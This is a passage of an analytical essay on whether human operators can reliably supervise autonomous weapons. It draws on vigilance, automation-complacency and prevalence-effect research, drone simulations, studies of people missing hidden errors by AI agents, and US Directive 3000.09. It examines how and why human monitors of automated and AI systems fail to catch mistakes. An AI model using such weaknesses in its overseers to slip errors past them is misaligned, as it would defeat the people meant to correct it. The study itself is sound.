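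Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did the gauge task by hand. Once the software took over, the group whose software varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 percent of the software's failures. The group whose software had constant reliability kept a low detection rate through two hours of testing. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off to simulate a complete breakdown. The constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the other group.

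The published version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), covers 40 people and gives the same result, with a substantial gap between the groups after about 20 minutes. The laboratory decline also tends to finish at roughly that point, but the 1992 data do not look like a vigilance decrement. The constant group detected few failures from early on, while the other group improved. A planner who looked only for a decline would miss the constant group's low overall detection rate.

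Participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. The researchers had told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, although they also warned that the software was imperfect. The group with changing reliability heard the same instructions and did much better, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between the groups. They may help explain why the group with constant reliability did so badly, and a commander could instead tell an overseer to concentrate on the automated system.

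The 1993 experiments also included people whose only task was to watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability changed. An overseer with no other duties might do much better than one who also talks on the radio and manages the launchers. But the software in the 1992 experiment failed at least twice every ten minutes, while a fielded weapon might go for months without a mistake.

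Sharpe and colleagues expect overseers to disengage further as AI becomes more reliable, so that they are least prepared when it fails. In the 1992 experiment, people whose software caught 14 of 16 malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose software caught 9. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because only six people worked at each reliability level and even the better software missed one malfunction in eight. Parasuraman and his co-workers suspected that complacency could also limit performance with software at least 99 percent reliable, but they did not test this.

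Another experiment in the same 1992 report comes closer to a weapon that works normally but judges badly. The software ran one of the three tasks and occasionally did it slightly wrong, for example by letting the steering target drift. The researchers asked participants to note these faults and report them at the end of a ten-minute period. They reported 50 percent of the faults in steering, 40 percent in the gauges and 25 percent in fuel management. Each figure comes from only six people, and some may have noticed a fault and then forgotten it. The researchers also did not ask after every period, because they did not want people to hunt for faults, so an overseer whose job is to look for them might catch more.

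### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the standard demonstration, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

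This effect is a difference in overall performance between sessions with common and rare targets, so it can affect an operator who has just sat down if he already expects targets to be rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments usually use brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the examiner moves on. Earlier evidence suggested that lasting signals protect an operator against much of the decline in performance over a watch, but they do not protect him against this effect.

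Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in normal work than in that session, where cancer was common. Mammogram readers whose detection rate stays steady over 40 cases may therefore have a rate that rarity has already lowered.

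The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. The only one that worked was adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. The more recent work found that intrinsic motivation and false feedback both reduced the effect. A military service could hardly rely on false feedback for long, because operators would eventually learn that it was false.

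For a weapon, the effect means that the overseer tends to catch a smaller share of mistakes as the system improves. The earlier formula for the best criterion shows by how much. Suppose that the overseer has a d′ of 2.5 and that letting a mistaken attack go ahead is ten times as bad as stopping a justified one. In 10,000 engagements:

| Mistakes by the system | Share the overseer stops | Mistaken attacks that go ahead | Justified attacks he stops |
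|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 98 | about 1,020 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | about 150 |
| 10 | 28% | 7 | about 10 |

The most reliable system is still the safest, because only seven mistaken attacks go ahead. But a hundredfold improvement in the system reduces the number of mistaken attacks that go ahead only about fourteenfold. A service that tested its overseers in exercises where every tenth engagement was wrong would find that they stopped 90 percent of mistakes. If it applied that figure to the most reliable system, it would expect one mistaken attack to go ahead instead of seven.

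People seem to adjust less than the formula predicts. When half the images contain a target, an observer might miss 7 percent of the targets and raise false alarms on 7 percent of the other images. If he weighs both errors equally, the formula predicts that he will miss about 53 percent of targets when only 1 percent of images contain one. Observers in Wolfe's experiment missed 30 percent. The table is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

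### Simulated drone missions

Most vigilance experiments include neither a weapon nor software that recommends targets. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) reports a simulation that included both, in which 131 students each supervised four drones for two hours. In the most relevant task, a photograph showed between two and seven tanks. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in their proportions and gun barrel length. Software marked the tanks it classed as enemies and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student had 20 seconds to open the image and confirm or reverse the recommendation.

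The software's recommendations were right 60 percent of the time for one group and 86.7 percent for the other. The group with the worse software stayed accurate for most of the first 45 minutes, then declined. Between 90 and 105 minutes, its accuracy was about two standard deviations below its starting level. The group with the better software reached its lowest point slightly earlier, at about one standard deviation below its starting level. Both groups recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the drones were near the end of their routes.

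The decline therefore began later than it usually does in laboratory studies. Its exact shape is uncertain, because each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine of these images. In an easier task, counting symbols, accuracy dropped sharply in the second and fourth periods and partly or fully recovered in between. Harder images in those periods would explain this better than tiredness. The fall in the strike task is more convincing because, with the worse software, it lasted for four periods in a row.

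Students also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes. In the simulation, an unopened image expired without a decision. If a weapon needed approval for each attack, the same lapse would prevent the attack. Under on-the-loop oversight, where the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes it, the lapse would let the attack go ahead.

Wohleber et al. found that tired students agreed less and less with the software's strike recommendations, instead of relying on it more as expected. They tended to trust the software more than its accuracy warranted at first and less than it warranted by the end. If overseers of real weapons did the same, they would stop more justified attacks late in a watch. But both versions of the software were often wrong, and a nearly perfect weapon would give its overseer fewer reasons to lose trust.

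In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues studied longer and quieter missions, in which participants supervised simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time, and their ability to stay focused on the task declined over the session. Even so, their responses to system-generated events generally became faster, perhaps because they had become used to the system.

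Distraction did not always harm the mission. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best participant scored only 1 percent below the best by switching attention back to the task at regular intervals. Cummings told MIT News that the question was whether people could pay enough attention "at the right time". In the simulation, system events helped show when that was. A weapon that has misidentified its target gives no such warning, because its software has classed the engagement as normal. An overseer who looks up when the engagement begins may also have lost track of what the target was doing beforehand, and must reconstruct this before judging whether the attack is right.

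### People who check an AI's judgement

Recent experiments on AI are more informative about whether people understand and overrule a machine's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants identified aircraft with the help of a guide, then saw advice from an AI and could change their answer. The study counted switching to match incorrect advice as automation bias. The rate was 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other.

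These rates are fairly reassuring, but the participants had already identified the object themselves, so they could compare the advice with their own judgment. An overseer who sees the system's label first has no such judgment to compare it with, though a planner could ask him to identify the object before the label appears, if there is time. The experiment also covered only errors in which people follow bad advice. The overseer's typical error would be to do nothing while a mistaken attack continues, and the paper leaves errors of omission to future work.

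Two studies of people who oversee AI agents on computer tasks suggest that looking carefully may not be enough to catch the agents' errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without any obvious sign. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that did not expose the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

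*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who read an AI agent's record of its steps missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Faster checking could matter a good deal to an operator with 20 seconds to stop an attack, even if the checking is no better. The gain in confidence gives commanders reason to be cautious when operators say they trust their own judgement. Neither study involved weapons or long watches, so they provide evidence about the second link in the chain but not about how performance changes over time.

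### Where the laboratory is too pessimistic

Rare errors and a trusted machine make oversight harder than the classic laboratory task, but other features of a post can make it easier. The most obvious is an alert, such as a tone that sounds whenever the weapon begins an engagement, so that the overseer does not have to find the engagement on a crowded screen. The National Academies describe an experiment in which louder sounds, introduced halfway through a listening task, increased detections for the rest of the session. The decline in detections seen in laboratory tasks is a poor guide to how often people would miss a loud alarm.

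If a system sends an alert for every engagement, the overseer must still judge which ones are wrong. If 999 alerts in 1,000 are for justified attacks, he will expect the next one to be justified too. Alerts work better if they pick out doubtful cases. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in 10,000 engagements and flags 500 engagements as doubtful, including eight of the ten mistakes. Mistakes are then 16 times as common among flagged engagements as among all engagements. By the same formula as before, the overseer would stop about 70 percent of those eight, or 56 percent of all mistakes, compared with 28 percent without flags. The two mistakes that the system did not flag would probably go ahead.

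Control over the pace also helps, as it seems to for mammogram readers. An officer who reviews a list of fixed targets hours before a strike can go back to a doubtful one, but a missile-defence crew cannot, because it must decide before the incoming missile arrives.

Training can remove the decline for some signals. In a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider, described by the National Academies, people practised a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, then performed steadily throughout the session. A military service could probably train overseers this way to recognise a known fault that always looks the same on the display. Training them to catch mistakes that no one has seen before would be much harder.

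Finally, the overseer may be less passive than a laboratory subject. Wohleber et al. describe two related experiments with simulated drones. In the first, detection of threat warnings declined during a task of about 32 minutes. In the second, participants who detected a threat could use the mouse to destroy it, and the decline disappeared. These participants could act on each threat they found, whereas an overseer might go for months without an attack to stop. Having him decide on every engagement would keep him busier, but the students who judged every strike recommendation still got worse in the second hour.

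## Deciding how much weight the vigilance argument can bear

The last step is to judge the argument as people use it in debates about autonomous weapons. Psychologists measure how detection changes during a particular task, but writers on weapons usually claim more broadly that people are too limited to supervise a machine well. The vigilance decrement is only one of the limits they have in mind.

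### How human limits enter the debate

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker come closest to the laboratory findings when they argue that watching an automated system for rare failures suits human attention very badly. Other criticisms of human supervision rest on different evidence. In *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018) rejects a level of human control in which software picks a target and a person approves it, because automation bias leads operators to stop looking for information that contradicts the computer's answer. He cites an experiment by Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators had trouble when the computer's recommendations were wrong.

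An operator can trust a computer too much from the first minute of a watch. Sharkey's criticism would therefore hold even if nobody's vigilance ever declined, and shorter shifts would not answer it. Overtrust and declining vigilance are easy to confuse because some writers on military AI describe complacency as watching a machine with less vigilance.

Human limits can also be an argument for autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Heller (2023) argues that critics of these weapons imagine an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and is immune to negative emotions. Real soldiers have biases, emotions and "physiological limitations", so he expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law of war better than people do. Someone who believes that nobody can supervise a weapon for long could therefore conclude either that armed forces should not use autonomous weapons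 or that they should use them without a supervisor. Vigilance experiments cannot settle which is right, because the answer depends on how often the weapon makes mistakes by itself, how many of those mistakes a supervisor would stop, and how many justified attacks the supervisor would also stop.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article that weighs human control against human certification, compares the problem to the everyday engineering problem of dividing jobs between people and machines. Designers need to know the strengths and limits of both, and the boundaries are not always clear. Vigilance research gives them a good reason to let a machine do the waiting and call a person when something needs judgement. But that works only if the machine can tell when to call, and a weapon that has misidentified its target usually cannot.

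### What defenders of supervision can answer

Defenders of human supervision disagree about how much of it a weapon needs. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), a commentary on a legal news site, describes possible rules ranging from a weaker requirement that a person be able to cancel, suspend or modify an attack to a stricter one that a person control and supervise the weapon "at all times". It favours supervision throughout the weapon's operation, with the ability to intervene, because of weaknesses in AI such as racial and gender bias.

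The vigilance evidence matters more for the stricter rule, which requires somebody to watch for as long as the weapon is active. But people can take turns. If a weapon is active for twelve hours, four people could rotate every half hour, each watching for three hours in total with 90 minutes off between turns. Mackworth's subjects recovered fully after a half-hour rest. The decrement therefore increases the number of people needed to follow the strict rule, which is a weaker objection than showing that nobody can follow it.

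Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, propose that the human control required by law should vary with the circumstances, according to "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it performs its tasks, and the "then" part gives the kind of control required. This fits the vigilance evidence better than a single rule for every weapon, because how much vigilance declines also varies with the task. A state could add to the "if" part how long the watch lasts, the time of day and how long the operator has to veto.

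Their rules also give the human more than one purpose. A person can act as a fail-safe who catches the weapon's errors, but can also be accountable for an attack and bring moral judgement to it. Vigilance experiments are mainly relevant to the fail-safe role. Someone who wants a person to answer for every attack has a reason to keep even a supervisor who catches few mistakes. But poor detection weakens that reason too, because it is unfair to hold supervisors responsible for errors they had little chance of noticing.

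The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross on limits for autonomous weapons, and both regard human control as a fundamental issue. Human control can involve more than watching. A commander who restricts a weapon to a small area for ten minutes controls it without depending on anyone to stay alert, so evidence about watchkeepers is not an objection to that kind of control.

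### What US policy requires of operators

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires that the design of autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon counts as operator-supervised if its design lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Because this definition concerns what the design allows, a weapon would still meet it if its operators rarely noticed a mistaken engagement.

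The directive puts most of its demands on training and equipment. Trained operators must be able to understand the display readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have had training in the system's capabilities and in using judgement. The weapon must also complete engagements within a time and area that match the operators' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input, which helps when an operator is inattentive.

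The directive does not mention vigilance, fatigue or the length of a watch. Its definition of a failure does include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, and the directive requires the services to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels. That rule arguably covers a supervisor who misses mistakes late in a shift, but no provision requires the services to measure whether this happens.

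Before the military fields an autonomous weapon, three senior officials must verify that its interfaces, training and procedures "have been demonstrated to allow" operators to exercise appropriate judgement. This review is the closest thing to a test of supervision, and a better safeguard than a general assurance about human control. But a service could presumably satisfy it with a short demonstration by a rested crew that expected a fault. It is also easier to show that operators can stop a mistaken attack than to show that they usually will.

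Weapons exempt from this review include operator-supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they engage materiel targets, meaning equipment such as missiles. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify. The exemption is sensible because delay in stopping a missile can kill the people under attack. These weapons must still go through realistic testing, and their operators still need certification. But a local air-defence crew may wait a long time and then have seconds to act, so the exemption removes the review's check on human judgement at posts where it would be especially useful. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

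This policy may change soon. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not seem to have published a new version by early December. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary about a revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement. Compressed testing would be a particular loss because the public evidence on overseers is too limited to replace it.

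More military personnel may also end up in the supervisory jobs that vigilance researchers worry about. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes unreleased US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine envisions moving from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine describes a possible future, so both statements could be true.

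### A worked four-hour watch

Consider an invented post where one operator supervises a weapon for four hours. All the figures are assumptions. Mistaken engagements are equally likely at any time, and the operator's detection rate, meaning the share of them that he notices, changes only once, after the first half-hour. Since a four-hour watch contains eight half-hours:

average detection = (rate in the first half-hour + 7 × rate afterwards) ÷ 8

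| Assumed pattern | First half-hour | Afterwards | Average | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decline | 90% | 85% | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Laboratory-sized decline | 90% | 70% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| No decline | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The operator in the bottom row shows no vigilance decrement but misses the most mistaken engagements. A study that reported only the change in detection over the watch would make him look like the best of the three. Even if an enemy knew about the decline and always attacked in the last hour, the operator in the middle row would notice 70 percent of mistaken engagements, ten points more than the operator in the bottom row. The middle row's average would drop to 60 percent only if detection after the first half-hour fell to about 56 percent.

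Suppose the commander has decided that operators must notice at least 80 percent. The operator with a small decline already meets this standard. The one with a laboratory-sized decline could meet it if the commander changed operators often enough and each fresh operator started at 90 percent. Halving the watch to two hours would raise the average only from 72.5 to 75 percent, because most of the watch would still be spent at the lower level. One-hour watches would give 80 percent, and half-hour watches 90 percent. No watch length would help the steady operator, who may be using a strict criterion, trusting the software too much or looking at a display that hides the error. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

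The presence or absence of a decline therefore doesn't show whether supervision is adequate. Detection is also only the first step in preventing a mistaken attack. At the rates assumed earlier for understanding a mistake, deciding to stop it and acting in time, the three operators would prevent 37, 31 and 26 percent of mistaken attacks. The best of them would meet the commander's standard for noticing mistakes but still let nearly two-thirds of mistaken attacks go ahead.

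### Three claims of different strength

People who cite vigilance research may be making any of three claims about supervision, and the evidence supports them to very different degrees.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does the evidence exist? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one can supervise for long | Unacceptable detection at every kind of post, even with rest, feedback and a good display | No, and several groups held steady | Weak |
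| Supervision gets worse at certain posts and hours | Hits and false alarms through the watch, at that post or a close match | Yes for some surveillance and inspection work, but only from simulations for weapons | Moderate |
| Armed forces must test whether supervision works | Signs that training, rank or a clean record cannot replace measurement | Yes | Strong |

The claim that no one can supervise for long is universal, so a few good counterexamples are enough to refute it. British mammogram readers found cancers at a steady rate over 40 cases. People in a sonar simulation who received injected signals did not get worse during four-hour watches on four consecutive nights. NORAD operators slowed only on the midnight shift.

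A defender of the claim could reply that none of these people was supervising a weapon. Mammogram readers set their own pace, and the sonar watch included four injected targets an hour. None of the experiments described here tested the narrower claim that nobody can watch a nearly faultless weapon for hours without help and reliably catch its rare mistakes, so that claim could still be true. In the closest experiment, students judged strike recommendations for two hours, but even the better software was wrong more than one time in eight.

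Direct evidence supports the claim that supervision gets worse at certain posts and hours. Performance declined among sonar watchkeepers without injected signals and baggage screeners who worked at high speed, and the drone students became less accurate in the second hour. This evidence justifies precautions such as shorter turns, more relief at night and injected signals. It is not precise enough for a commander to predict how far detection will fall at a post that nobody has measured, and it has little bearing on whether a state should ban a weapon.

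The claim that armed forces must test supervision is partly a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof. It would be reasonable even if Mackworth had found no decline in vigilance. Trained baggage screeners differed widely in how many weapons they found, and people who supervised software of constant reliability missed many failures from early on. Neither problem would show on an operator's certificate. Disagreement about how much vigilance declines is another reason to test, because a planner cannot safely assume either a large decline or none.

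A critic might object that no exercise can reproduce war, so a strict testing rule would in effect ban the weapons. The objection has some force, because a supervisor who fails a test may still be much better than none, provided that he seldom stops justified attacks. A sensible rule would use the test result to decide whether to field the weapon at all and what other limits it needs, such as a smaller area or fewer kinds of target.

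The test also has to be large. Suppose a service wants to be 95 percent confident that its overseers notice at least 85 percent of mistaken engagements. If it stages 60 mistakes, it can accept at most four misses. Overseers who notice 95 percent of mistakes would pass about four times in five. Those who notice 90 percent meet the standard but would pass only about one time in four, so a service that expected that rate would need to stage more mistakes. The calculation assumes that misses are independent. To show that overseers also meet the standard during the hardest part of the watch, the service would have to stage the mistakes then.

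People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the service must also keep the staged mistakes rare. If one engagement in 1,000 is mistaken, 60 mistakes require 60,000 simulated engagements. At a hundred an hour, that would take ten operators fifteen four-hour watches each. The service could afford this for a major weapon, but a hundred engagements an hour is much busier than most posts. The test could therefore overstate how well the overseers would perform on a real watch, or understate it if they felt rushed.

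A service would need to keep collecting data after fielding a system, and there are signs that it might not. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages it. Some projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered the systems rather than their operators' attention. But a service that does not monitor its software in use is probably not recording how often operators catch the software's mistakes.

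### Where the argument goes wrong

Writers sometimes cite an accident as a vigilance failure when there is no evidence that time on watch played a part. In the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft, the system had misclassified the aircraft and the crews had very little time to decide. For an accident to support the vigilance argument, investigators would need to establish how long the operator had been watching, what the display showed, and whether a rested operator would have seen the problem.

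Another error is to count the effects of sleep loss as effects of time on watch. Either could explain why the NORAD operators slowed on the midnight shift. Relief after 30 minutes may help with time on watch, but it will do much less for sleepiness if the replacement is just as tired. A service can separate the two effects by staggering start times. If one operator starts at midnight and another at 3 a.m., then at 3.30 they will have been watching for different lengths of time. If only the first has slowed, time on watch is the likelier cause. If both have slowed equally compared with their own daytime performance, the hour probably matters more. The comparison is fair only if both have had similar sleep and woken at similar times.

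Evidence from one kind of supervision can also mislead when applied to another. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The confusion matters here because, when an operator's attention lapses, an attack that needs approval does not happen, while an attack that only a veto can stop goes ahead. A study in which tired operators missed requests for approval may therefore be good evidence of missed opportunities to fire, but it does not measure how many mistaken attacks a supervisor with a veto would allow.

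Supporters of supervision are wrong to treat a lack of reported failures as proof that operators are doing well. Suppose a weapon makes one mistake in 1,000 engagements and fires 50 times a year. It would make no mistakes in about 95 percent of years, so even an overseer who would miss every mistake would usually have a perfect record for the year. That record wouldn't be evidence of poor supervision either, because there were no mistakes to catch. To judge operators, a commander needs to know how many mistaken engagements they have faced, in service or in tests, and how many of those they stopped.
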